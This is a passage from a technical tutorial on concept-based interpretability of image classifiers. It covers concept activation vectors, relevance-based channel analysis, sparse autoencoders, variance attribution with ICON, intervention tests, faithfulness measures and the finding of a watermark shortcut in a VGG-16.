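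An average of the weights would be less reliable, because positive and negative weights can cancel. For example, if a position has weights of 0.6 and −0.6, their average is zero, but if the gradients are 1 and −1, the position adds 1.2 to the sensitivity.

When the researchers restricted red objects to one side of the image, or greyed out the centre or edges of striped photographs, the heatmaps showed high norms where the concept could still appear. The norms were even across the image when the concept could appear anywhere, but only after averaging over many CAVs. Each individual CAV for "striped" had an uneven pattern that changed with the random images, so a heatmap from one CAV can't show whether the concept examples are biased.

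Some variation in a CAV's norm across image positions is legitimate. In the melanoma network, the CAV norms for clinical concepts were highest in the centre, where the photographs show the lesion. If location should not matter, the user can flip or shift the examples, or average the CAV over positions as Visual-TCAV does.

CAVs can also be used to test whether a network's response to a concept depends on its location. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network with classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and computed separate CAVs for stripes on each side. For this class, the left-hand CAVs had high TCAV scores, while the scores of the right-hand CAVs often did not differ significantly from chance, so the network's response to stripes depended on their position. The same comparison can check, for a particular concept and class, the common assumption that convolutional networks respond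 to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears. A vision transformer trained on the same task also gave different scores for left and right, but the differences were much smaller.

### Forcing vectors apart

When balanced examples are not available, one can change the vectors instead. Erogullari and colleagues compute all the CAVs together and penalise any that are not perpendicular:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\,\lVert CC^\top - I\rVert_F^2 .$$

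The first term uses the Pattern-CAV objective to keep each vector close to its concept's direction. Each row of $C$ is one CAV of length 1, so the entries of $CC^\top$ are the cosines between the CAVs. If all the vectors were perpendicular, $CC^\top$ would equal the identity matrix $I$. The notation $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ means the sum of the squared entries. For two vectors with cosine $c$, the penalty is $2c^2$, or about 1.9 for the A and B vectors above. The user can also give more weight to chosen pairs, such as "beard" and "necktie".

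The weight $\alpha$ balances the two aims. When $\alpha$ is zero, the vectors don't change. When it is very large, they are likely to become random perpendicular directions that no longer represent the concepts. Erogullari and colleagues therefore use AUC to track how well each vector still separates images with its concept from images without it.

They tested the method on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits with 40 labelled attributes, using a VGG16 and a ResNet18 trained to recognise blond hair. They also used FunnyBirds, a set of synthetic birds, and gave 70% of the birds with each type of beak a particular type of tail. In all four combinations of dataset and network, the vectors became perpendicular or nearly so. The average AUC usually rose a little at first, then settled slightly below its starting value. For the VGG16 on CelebA, values of $\alpha$ between 0.0001 and 1 gave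 the best results, with perpendicular vectors and an AUC slightly above the baseline. Larger values made the AUC fall sharply.

The averages combine gains and losses for different attributes. In the VGG16, AUC rose most for the "pale skin" vector and fell most for the "young" vector. But AUC is an imperfect guide, because when two concepts are correlated in the data, a vector for one can score well by including the other. The fall for "young" could mean that the vector lost part of that concept, or only that it stopped using other attributes common among young people. Measuring AUC on images balanced for those attributes would distinguish these cases.

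Image generation gives more direct evidence. Erogullari and colleagues added the "necktie" vector to a generative model's internal representation of a portrait. The original vector added a necktie but also a moustache and glasses, while the perpendicular vector added the necktie with much less of the other two. They also used perpendicular vectors to suppress a shortcut with less damage to other concepts.

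### When right angles are wrong

The penalty assumes that concept vectors should be perpendicular. This works for A and B, whose vectors (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1) are tilted towards each other by the same amount. Rotating both apart equally until they are perpendicular gives the true directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Now suppose the network represents A as (1, 0) and B as (0.6, 0.8), and the user has estimated both correctly. The class logit depends only on the second activation, so the sensitivities are 0 for A and 0.8 for B. If the penalty turns both vectors equally until they are perpendicular, the sensitivities become −0.32 and 0.95. A then appears to count against the class, although adding A doesn't change the logit.

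Some concepts are also related by nature. Nicolson and colleagues give the example of "blue" and "sky" and argue that one should not treat such concepts as independent. With a "sky" vector that contains no blue, the user can test only how the class responds to whatever else makes up a sky. That may be worth testing, but it differs from the user's original question about sky.

If two vectors are similar with ordinary examples but not with balanced ones, the similarity came from the examples, and the penalty is a reasonable substitute when balancing is impractical. If they stay similar with balanced examples, the network probably represents the concepts together, and using the penalty to separate the vectors would hide that.

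### Channels that respond alike

CRP's channels don't depend on a set of concept examples, but they may still not correspond to distinct concepts. Several channels can look as if they represent the same thing. To find such groups, Achtibat and colleagues compare two channels, $p$ and $q$, on each other's reference samples:

$$\rho_{qp} = \tfrac12\big(\cos_{qp} + \cos_{pq}\big).$$

Here $\cos_{qp}$ is the average cosine between the two channels' activation maps over the reference samples of $q$, and $\cos_{pq}$ is the same average over the reference samples of $p$. In one layer of a VGG-16, this measure grouped the four button channels whose relevance for "remote control" and "laptop computer" differed.

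| Channel | Reference samples | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop computer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard keys | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Both round and angular buttons | None | None or weakly negative |

Merging the four channels into one "button" concept based on their activations alone would simplify the explanation but hide how the network tells the two classes apart. If the relevances for a remote control were 3, 2, −4 and 0, they would sum to 1, and the merged concept would seem almost unimportant. It therefore makes sense to combine channels only if their relevances match for each class of interest.

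Similar reference samples are also not enough to show that two concepts are the same. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish are similar in meaning, but a network that has to distinguish the two animals may use them very differently.

### Channels with several meanings

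A single channel can also respond to unrelated things. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) found a ResNet channel that responded to both lipstick and boars, and another that responded to both hairy dogs and mazes. A name that fits only one of the two would be wrong whenever the other activates the channel.

Their method splits such a channel according to what activates it. For each of the channel's 100 most activating images, they compute how much every unit $i$ in the layer below contributed,

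$$R_i = a_i\,\frac{\partial a_k}{\partial a_i},$$

where $a_k$ is the activation of the channel. They then sort the images into two clusters with similar contributions and treat each cluster as a separate "virtual" channel. A new image belongs to the virtual channel with the closest cluster centre.

For example, suppose a channel adds the activations of a "hair" unit and a "corridor" unit and ignores a "ball" unit. In that order, the three units' activations are (5, 0, 8) for a dog with a ball, (5, 0, 0) for a dog alone and (0, 5, 0) for a maze. The activations for the dog alone are closer to those for the maze than to those for the dog with the ball. The units' contributions to the channel are (5, 0, 0) for both dogs and (0, 5, 0) for the maze, so clustering by contributions groups the dogs together. In tests on real networks, clustering by contributions produced groups of more similar pictures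 than clustering by activations. Similarity was measured with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, so these tests don't show whether people would find the groups clearer.

Splitting every channel in two would also divide channels that have only one meaning. SemanticLens provides a score for deciding which ones need it. The method crops a channel's reference samples with CRP, converts them into vectors with a model such as CLIP and sorts them into two clusters. With $u_1$ and $u_2$ as the sums of the vectors in each cluster, the score is

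$$1 - \cos(u_1, u_2).$$

In a study with more than 200 participants, this score and related ones correlated above 0.74 with people's judgements. Narrow networks such as ResNet18 tended to have more channels with several meanings, probably because they have fewer channels to share among concepts. Vision transformers also scored worse than convolutional networks. Penalising activations during training, so that fewer units are active at once, made channels clearer and less mixed.

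A high score is a reason to look more closely at a channel, but it doesn't prove that the channel has several meanings. The class-specific samples for channel 457 were strawberries, ambulances and hens. This channel might score high because the objects are so different, although they share the colour red. A channel with several meanings can also score low, because its most activating images may show only one of them. Class-specific reference samples help with both problems. For channel 361, they showed whiskers for "puma", threads for "spider web" and lettering for "safe".

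### Replacing channels with learned features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way around mixed channels. They write an activation vector as

$$x = \sum_i a_i v_i + b + \varepsilon,$$

where each $v_i$ is the direction of one feature and $a_i$ is that feature's strength. Most of the $a_i$ are zero for any given image. The constant $b$ is the same for all images, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the features fail to reproduce.

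Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, trained sparse autoencoders with 30,000 features on the final layer of several versions of CLIP. To measure how much a feature contributes to the match $y$ between an image and a text, they use

$$R_j = a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j},$$

which estimates how far $y$ would fall without the feature. The result is a relevance for each feature, much like CRP's relevance for each channel. Removing features in this order lowered the match faster than the other rankings they tried.

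The features covered many more concepts than earlier alternatives, matching 5,363 different labels compared with fewer than 500 for principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most). But most of the features were unclear, meaning that their top images had little in common. The clearer ones tended to have stronger activations, so the features that matter most for a prediction are often easier to interpret than average.

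A clear feature may still combine two concepts. In a skin-lesion classifier, one feature responded to a red hue. Redness can be a valid sign of disease in the lesion but not in the background. The name "red hue" covers both, so the user also has to know which part of the image activates the feature.

In a transformer, the position of the highest activation may not show which part of the image activated a feature, because attention moves information between patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, use AttnLRP to trace each feature's activation back to the input. One feature, which they call "despair", was most active on a patch of floor, but the relevance map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature became active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face, so naming it after its most active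 patch could have been misleading.

Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Displaced features were rare in early layers but made up about 14% of those checked in layer 22. When they added patches to a blank image in order of relevance, a feature's activation recovered faster than when they added the most active patches first. The relevance maps show what triggers a feature, but not whether the feature affected a prediction.

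### A short checklist

1. **Similarity matrix.** Compute several CAVs for every concept, with different random images, and compare all pairs. Look closely at any two concepts whose similarity comes near the values on the diagonal. Repeat this in each layer under study, because vectors can differ between layers.
2. **Balanced examples.** For each suspicious pair, make the second concept equally common in the concept and non-concept sets, then recompute the CAV and its TCAV score. If the score changes a lot, the original result depended on the second concept.
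3. **Spatial norms.** In convolutional layers, average the norms over many CAVs and compare the heatmap with where the concept should appear. If it is uneven without good reason, flip or move the examples.
4. **Class-specific reference samples.** For CRP channels and learned features, collect separate samples for each class of interest. Use a different name for each class if the samples differ, and don't merge channels whose relevances have opposite signs.

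## Checking that the model uses the concept for the class

Even a CAV that represents income and nothing else may point to something the network ignores when it makes a diagnosis.

### Concepts a layer carries but never uses

A layer's activations keep much of the information in the input, whether or not later layers need it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using networks that take two sentences and classify whether the second follows from the first. They trained some of the networks only on past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe, a classifier that predicts a property from a layer's activations, to tell past from present tense in other sentences. For one type of network, the probe was 82.8% accurate, compared with 82.9% for a network trained on an equally large sample of ordinary sentences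 and 50% for guessing.

Much of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When a network of the same type started with random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell from 82% to 61%. We can therefore learn little about the task from the probe's success. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, later layers may never use a property that a probe can read.

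### Concepts that accompany the class

TCAV multiplies the CAV by the gradient of the class logit, so an unused concept is sure to show no effect only if its CAV contains nothing the class uses. If 90% of the examples of a microscope lens show melanomas and 10% of the other examples do, the lens CAV points partly towards melanoma. A network that does not use the lens can then have a sensitivity of 0.62 to it, as in the earlier example with concepts A and B.

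Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, produced the error in a network trained to tell whether the bar in a picture was horizontal or vertical. In the training data, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones were red, and the rest were green. The network learned to ignore colour and gave the same answer when the researchers recoloured a bar. Yet the TCAV score for colour was 1.0. Taking the red and green examples from one class at a time would remove the correlation between colour and orientation from the CAV.

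### Dividing a layer's variance among all the concepts

Rane and colleagues argue that examining concepts one at a time causes such errors. Their method, ICON, measures how much of a layer's variance each concept explains, given all the other concepts and the outcome, such as the diagnosis.

1. Label every input in the auditing dataset with all the concepts and its true outcome.
2. Find the weighted combination of activations and the weighted combination of labels that vary together most strongly.
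3. Subtract what these combinations account for and repeat, until a new pair adds almost nothing.
4. Within each pair, rank the concepts and the outcome by their weight. Add them to a regression in that order, and credit each one with the extra variance it explains.
5. Add up the credits over all pairs, and report the remaining variance as unexplained.

Step 2 is a standard technique called partial least squares. With $H$ as the layer's activations and $C'$ as the table of concept and outcome labels, it solves

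$$\max_{u,\,v}\ \mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\ C'v), \qquad \lVert u\rVert = \lVert v\rVert = 1 .$$

The final credits and the unexplained share always sum to 1, so users can compare them across layers.

The order in step 4 matters when labels overlap. Suppose sex alone explains 40% of the variance in one combination of activations, the diagnosis alone explains 15%, and the two together explain 45%. Statistical methods differ in how they divide the 10 percentage points that sex and diagnosis share.

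| Rule | Sex | Diagnosis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each on its own (marginal R²) | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Loss when it is left out (partial R²) | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Average over both orders (Shapley) | 35 | 10 | 45 |
| Strongest first (ICON) | 40 | 5 | 45 |

ICON gives the whole overlap to the stronger variable, so a concept that only accompanies something more important receives little.

### How ICON performed

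Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on 90 networks trained on synthetic images. They controlled how the images were generated, so they could vary each concept and measure how much of a layer's variance it caused. Of the 100 concepts in their pool, 85 had no influence on the images. Each method received 30 concepts and 500 images. A method's error is the share of total importance that it misassigns.

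| Layer | ICON | Best of seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One layer before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The other methods made most of their errors on concepts that were correlated with an influential one and on concepts that affected both the image and the outcome. When the correlation between an irrelevant concept and an influential one rose from 0 to 0.6, the probe's score for the irrelevant concept grew 8- to 12-fold, while ICON's score hardly changed. ICON needed about 250 labelled images to reach its usual accuracy, whereas partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it in the layer before the logit.

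The correct answer in this test was a share of variance, which puts CAVs and probes at a disadvantage because they measure something else. But the best competitors in all three layers also measured variance, so the difference in scale doesn't explain ICON's lead over them.

Rane and colleagues next took the skin-cancer network trained on images without the artificial microscope lens and audited it on nine datasets, in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. They scored nine artifacts and nine diagnoses, so an equal split would give each 5.6%. In the last two layers, ICON gave the lens less than 1% on every dataset. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation to as much as 12%, and the CAV scores stayed high throughout. The results were similar for a timestamp that was absent from every network's training images.

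ICON also detected the lens when a network did rely on it. Across ten networks trained with the lens in 0% to 90% of melanoma images, the lens's share at the output rose from about 0% to 43%.

Rane and colleagues treat the correct value for the clean network as zero because it could not have learned to use the lens. But a network can respond to something it never saw in training. A dark ring around the picture might raise the melanoma logit because it resembles something the network did see. Running each photograph through the clean network with and without the lens would show whether the lens affects the logit.

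The researchers then applied ICON to two networks that take brain scans as input. The first distinguished binge drinkers from other people with 60% accuracy, where chance was 50%. ICON attributed the explained variance at the output mainly to sex, and drinking added almost nothing once sex was taken into account. A probe also ranked several health-related concepts highly. A new network trained on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated had an accuracy of 53.3%. This loss of about two thirds of the above-chance accuracy supports ICON's result, though there may still be a weak signal besides sex.

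The second network estimated people's age. ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in its estimates to true age and under 1% to a few other concepts combined, and left about 22% unexplained. The probe gave high scores to employment status, sex and household income, all of which ICON scored close to zero. Rane and colleagues checked eight concepts in two ways:

- They built test sets in which a concept no longer correlated with age. This was possible for six of the eight, and the average error never changed by more than 0.07 years.
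- They tested whether the estimates still depended on each concept after accounting for age and the other seven. Three did: scan date, reaction time and frequency of drinking. These were the three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

Employment status was the probe's top concept after age. It was also one of the two concepts for which the researchers could not build a test set. The second check showed no significant dependence on employment status.

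### Three assumptions behind ICON

ICON assumes that layers encode concepts linearly. Suppose an activation is +1 or −1 with equal frequency when a concept is present, and 0 when it is absent. Its average is zero in both cases, so a linear method doesn't detect the concept, although the next layer could detect it from the activation's absolute value. In the skin-cancer networks, about 80% or more of the variance in every hidden layer remained unexplained. Some of that may come from unlabelled concepts and some from nonlinear encoding, and ICON can't separate the two. The percentages for the lens exclude this unexplained variance.

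Giving shared variance to the strongest contributor is also a convention, which Rane and colleagues chose to reduce false alarms. It can hide a real shortcut if the artifact and the diagnosis almost always occur together in the auditing dataset, because the diagnosis may then be credited with the artifact's share. The skin-cancer tests don't cover this case, because for networks that relied on the lens, the researchers reported the lens's score only on data where its correlation with melanoma was 0.30. If users can choose the auditing data, it is therefore safer to use data in which the suspected artifact and the class are only weakly correlated.

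The third assumption is that variance in a layer reflects importance. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that learned to output both an easy feature and a hard one perfectly. The easy feature still accounted for far more of the variance in the second-to-last layer. *Representation biases* (2025) attributes such gaps partly to networks learning simpler features first. A concept can therefore account for little of the variance in a hidden layer even when the output depends on it completely.

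This objection is weaker at the logit, where the variance is that of the output itself. Even there, a share of variance doesn't measure the size of an effect. In the network where the lens had a 43% share, it accounted for only 7 percentage points of accuracy. ICON is also purely observational, and Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results with targeted tests.

### Changing the concept and measuring the output

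An intervention test changes the concept, keeps everything else the same and measures the change in output. Goyal and colleagues call the average change the causal concept effect:

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\,|\,do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(I)\,|\,do(C=0)\big].$$

Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, and $do(C=1)$ means that someone adds the concept to the image instead of selecting images that already have it. The difference matters because selected images also contain whatever usually accompanies the concept.

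The exact effect is easy to compute for the coloured bars by recolouring each one. Goyal and colleagues trained networks on data with different proportions of red bars, and also tried to estimate the effect with a generative model that produced pairs of images differing only in colour.

| Red among horizontal / vertical bars | True effect | Estimate from generated pairs | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
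| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 99% / 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.96 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

TCAV measures how often the effect is positive, while CaCE measures its size, so a TCAV score of 0.96 next to an effect of 0.39 is not necessarily an error. TCAV clearly fails in the first row, because colour had no effect there.

Photographs are harder to edit than images of bars. The generative model learns from the same data as the classifier, so it may add cars whenever it adds bicycles. When Goyal and colleagues used it to edit existing pictures instead of generating both images of a pair, the estimates for the bars were often far too low, such as 0.04 instead of 0.39. They suggest checking that changing the class itself has a large effect and that changing a meaningless label has none, though an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong. The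 method also assumes that one concept can change while the others stay fixed, which is impossible for concepts that exclude each other.

Averaging can also hide a concept's influence. If a concept raises the class probability by 0.3 in half the images and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, its causal concept effect is zero. Looking at the change in each image reveals the influence.

### Changing the activations instead

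When editing the input is impractical, a researcher can remove the concept inside the network. They can switch off a channel, as in the test where switching off dog channels lowered the frisbee logit. With a CAV, they can change the activations' coordinate along the vector. In the earlier example with the activation (5, 0) and the CAV (0.6, 0.8), the coordinate was 3 and the sensitivity was 2, so setting the coordinate to 0 lowers the output from 10 to 4. If images without the concept have an average coordinate of 1, setting it to 1 is more realistic and lowers the output only to 6.

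A concept may also be readable from several directions, so removing one direction may not remove the concept. Amnesic probing, a method from 2021, trains a linear probe, removes the direction it found, trains another on what is left, and repeats. It then measures how the network's behaviour changes. The study that introduced the method found that a probe's accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance to the task, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026). *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) stresses that the removal must erase the property completely and leave unrelated information intact.

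A small network shows why completeness matters. Suppose two channels both respond to stripes, and the logit is

$$h = a_1 + \max(0,\ a_2 - a_1).$$

With both activations at 5, the logit is 5. Switching off either channel alone leaves it at 5, because the other channel is still at 5. Switching off both lowers it to 0. Someone who tested the channels one at a time would conclude that the network doesn't use stripes, even though the whole logit depends on them.

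### When the altered activations are unnatural

The main objection to these tests is that the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric example. If a layer's natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Copying the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) produces (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They also found that three common ways of altering activations in real networks, including moving them along a difference of means, produce activations that depart from the natural ones.

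An unnatural activation can switch on a part of the network that ordinary inputs never do. Suppose a logit includes the term $5\max(0, a-4)$, but the activation $a$ never exceeds 3 on real images. The term is then always zero on those images, and the class does not depend on $a$. If a researcher raises $a$ from 2 to 5, the logit rises by 5, and the concept appears to support the class. Grant and colleagues call such departures from natural activations pernicious.

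Other departures are harmless, such as moving an activation far outside its usual range when no later layer uses it. Whether a departure matters also depends on the claim. How the output changed matters to someone explaining ordinary predictions, but may not matter to someone who only wants to steer the output.

One remedy is to keep the altered activations close to natural ones. Grant and colleagues took a method that learns which direction to alter and added a training penalty for departures from natural activations. In a large language model, the penalty reduced these departures without reducing the method's accuracy. They present this as a first step, since the penalty shrinks all departures without identifying which are harmful.

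Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether anyone can distinguish alterations that work for the right reason from those that work for the wrong one. They planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were inactive on ordinary prompts but could respond to altered activations, so Liu and Chen knew which alterations had worked for the wrong reason. In a task where the alteration had to switch the model's next word between "he" and "she", two common measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying the wrong-mechanism successes, with AUCs between 0.21 and 0.46.

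Their own test holds each unit in the layers after the alteration within the range it has in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the effect disappears. When the pathway pushed individual units out of their usual range, the AUC was between 0.82 and 1.00. When every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the AUC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version did better in most of these cases.

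The problem was rare in the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful alterations relied on units outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one setting, where the researchers had prevented the alteration from using the genuine direction. Methods that search for any direction that changes the output were especially likely to find the planted pathways. A CAV is derived from examples rather than from such a search, so it should be less prone to this problem, but a large step along it can still push units outside their usual range.

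Two other precautions follow from the objection. One is to take an infinitesimal step, as TCAV does, which stays close to natural activations but can't show what removing the concept entirely would do. The other is to edit the input and let the network compute its own activations, as Kim and colleagues did when they removed the captions from photographs. An edited photograph can be unnatural too, but people can look at it and judge whether it is.

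### Whether an explanation reproduces the output

Another check is whether the concepts and their importances are enough to reconstruct what the network computed. Kumar and Ahuja call this faithfulness in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (CVPR 2026), and argue that earlier measures of it were flawed in two ways.

Some measures delete the most important concepts and treat a large fall in accuracy as a sign of a good explanation. As described above, setting a concept to zero may not remove it cleanly, and the result may be unnatural. Other measures use a complicated calculation to rebuild the output from the concepts. One trains an extra network with about a million parameters, so a good score may reflect that network instead of the explanation. These measures also don't use the importance scores that the user sees.

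Their alternative, SURF, uses only what the explanation contains. For class $i$, it multiplies the strength $p_{i,k}$ of each concept in the image by the concept's importance $\alpha_{i,k}$ and adds up the results:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, p_{i,k}.$$

It then compares these sums with the network's logits, converts both to probabilities, and compares those too. The error in the probabilities is half the sum of their absolute differences. If the network gives three classes probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and the explanation gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, the error is (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05)/2 = 0.30.

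Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures by starting with an exact explanation, which used the network's own final weights. They then replaced its importances with random values, and finally its concepts too. A sound measure should show zero error for the exact explanation and more error after each replacement. The table shows the error in the probabilities under SURF and two earlier measures.

| Explanation | SURF | ICE's measure | ConceptSHAP's measure |
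|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances and concepts | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure did not notice the random importances, and ConceptSHAP's version here rated the completely random explanation best.

Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to evaluate seven methods that find concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. On a ResNet-50 that recognised 101 kinds of object, sparse autoencoders had the lowest error, at 0.195, compared with 0.426 for the subspace method MCD and 0.878 for CRAFT. MCD still gave the same top class as the network 99.4% of the time, and CRAFT 90.6%. An explanation can therefore match the network's top class but badly misrepresent the scores of the other classes.

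These figures depend partly on what SURF requires. MCD's contributions add up to the logit only if the remainder that no concept covers is included, and SURF leaves this remainder out because users can't interpret it. Most of the methods find concepts from images of one class, while SURF tests them on images of every class. A user who wants to know only why a photograph of a zebra scored highly for "zebra" may not need the test on other classes. SURF also works only in the final layer, and Kumar and Ahuja did not test it on CAVs from user-defined concepts.

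Low error would still not prove that the network uses the named concepts. If neckties and beards always occurred together in the test images, an explanation based on neckties could reproduce the output of a network that used only beards. Changing one in the images without changing the other would reveal the mistake.

### What relevance adds to activation

Because CRP starts from the class score, a channel cannot gain relevance merely because its concept accompanies the class in the auditing dataset.

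The genomics study *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* uses this to distinguish the information a network encodes from the information it uses. Its procedure, CUTTIE, sorts a layer's units into a tree of groups with similar scores. Starting with the whole layer, it tests whether a group's scores add information about the true outcome to what the remaining units provide. It tests the smaller groups within a group only if that group passes. The scores can be activations, which show what the units encode, or CRP relevances, which also reflect how the network uses them.

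Smaller groups face a stricter threshold, which keeps the chance of any false finding in the layer below a chosen level:

$$p_C \cdot \frac{M}{|C|} \le \alpha,$$

where $p_C$ is the test's p-value for group $C$, $|C|$ is its size and $M$ is the number of units in the layer. With 32 units and $\alpha$ = 0.05, the whole layer needs a p-value of at most 0.05, a group of eight needs 0.0125 and a single unit needs about 0.0016.

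The researchers checked this on a simulated layer with four sets of eight units:

| Units | Carry information about the outcome | Used by the network | Found with activations | Found with CRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9–16 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 17–24 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 25–32 | No | No | No | No |

With enough data, CUTTIE found nearly all the units it should. Selecting the eight units with the highest relevance instead found only about half of units 1–8, because units 17–24 had equally high relevance.

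The study counts that as an error, but the right choice depends on the user's aim. Units 17–24 act as shortcuts because the network relies on them although they carry no information about the true outcome. Someone auditing the network needs to find these units, which a ranking by relevance includes but CUTTIE filters out. Comparing the two lists could therefore reveal possible shortcuts. Each candidate needs further checking, since a unit may also be missing from CUTTIE's list because the test had too little data.

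CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 units across five layers of a network that predicts DNA activity in 12 types of zebrafish cell. Many responded to DNA patterns with a known role in the matching cell type, such as the pattern that the protein GATA2 binds in endoderm cells. The network had received no information about these patterns in training, so the match independently supports the selection, but it doesn't show that the patterns cause the activity. In one simulation, CUTTIE with CRP selected four shortcut units because their patterns often occurred together with informative patterns that the network did not use.

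### Comparing two classes by relevance

Relevance can also help explain why a network chose one class over another. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) describes a method for a VGG16 that distinguishes teapots from vases. For a teapot photograph, the method finds the vase photograph with the most similar activations, ranks the channels of both by CRP relevance and lists the channels that appear for only one. The researchers did this separately for four ranges, each covering a quarter of the total relevance.

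| Range of relevance | Median number of channels listed |
|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 17 |
| Second quarter | 40 |
| Third quarter | 78 |
| Lowest quarter | 100 |

They conclude that highly relevant concepts give shorter and simpler explanations. Much of this follows from how they defined the ranges. A few strong channels make up the first quarter of the relevance, while many weak ones make up the last, so more channels can differ in the last quarter.

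Altering the picture also changed the explanations. Turning it upside down changed their length significantly only in the lowest range, while tilting it by 10 degrees did so in the other three. Adding noise changed their length in every range, but the paper reports shorter explanations in its results and longer ones in its discussion. The researchers did not examine which concepts changed.

A channel on such a list is relevant to the teapot photograph and not to the vase photograph, but it may not have helped the model distinguish the two classes. The photographs differ in many ways, and a channel may raise both logits equally. Switching off the channel and measuring how the gap between the teapot and vase logits changes would test this directly.

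### What relevance cannot prove

Relevance describes how the network arrived at one score, which is different from how that score would change if the concept were missing. In the network with two stripes channels, the logit of 5 comes entirely from the first term, so the first channel receives all the relevance and the second receives none, but switching off the first channel doesn't change the logit. A channel can therefore have high relevance even when the prediction doesn't depend on it, and a channel with zero relevance may still be necessary in other circumstances.

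The channel's name may also be wrong or incomplete. For example, a "stripes" channel may also respond to high contrast. Reducing the contrast in the photograph while keeping the stripes could show which of the two the model uses for the class. Switching off the channel can't show this, because it removes both.

When a claim is about causes, CRP is best used to choose what to test. A user can rank the channels by relevance, switch off the strongest ones singly and together, and then edit the named concept in the input. If switching off the channels and editing the input both change the output, that is good evidence that the network uses the concept for that class. Tests on the network alone cannot show whether the concept causes the disease or the DNA activity.

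## Finding a shortcut in a classifier and removing it

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a valid reason for it. Achtibat and colleagues found one in a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, starting from a watermarked photograph of a safe.

### The watermark on the safe

The ordinary heatmap was brightest in a horizontal band across the middle of the photograph, where the watermark lies. To find out what the network had detected there, Achtibat and colleagues ranked the channels of one convolutional layer by their relevance within the watermark region alone. Channels 203, 361 and 483 were the most relevant.

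The top channels all showed the contrast already described for channel 361. Their most activating images suggested that they detect white strokes, while the images chosen by RelMax suggested written characters. If the channels detect written characters, a shortcut is much more likely, because a watermark's lettering is not part of the safe, whereas white strokes could be, for example as marks on its dial.

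To test how much the prediction depended on the watermark, the researchers switched off the 20 channels most relevant in that region, one after another, and recorded the network's confidence in its top four classes. The channels had helped the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without them.

This result comes from a single photograph, and switching off the channels for white strokes may also remove valid details of the safe. Painting out the watermark would be a cleaner test. In another example, Achtibat and colleagues found a prediction that depended strongly on such an artifact.

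### Other classes that use the same channel

The analysis can also run in reverse, from a channel to the images and classes in which it has the most relevance. For channel 361, the top classes included "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener", as well as "safe". Photographs in all of these classes had similar watermarks in a thin white font that people easily overlook. Heatmaps for channel 361, computed for each photograph's correct class, confirmed that the channel's relevance came from the lettering. Cleaning up only the photographs of safes would therefore have left the shortcut in place for several other classes.

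The search also showed that the classifier has valid uses for the channel, such as detecting a puma's whiskers and a spider web's threads. Deleting the channel would remove this evidence along with the watermark, so Achtibat and colleagues suggest correcting only the affected classes. They did not measure how much accuracy on pumas or spider webs would fall without the channel.

A class-specific correction is difficult because channel 361 is in a middle layer, and its output reaches every class through the same later layers. There is no single connection from the channel to "safe" to cut, so the later layers have to learn to treat the channel differently for different classes.

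### Searching many predictions at once

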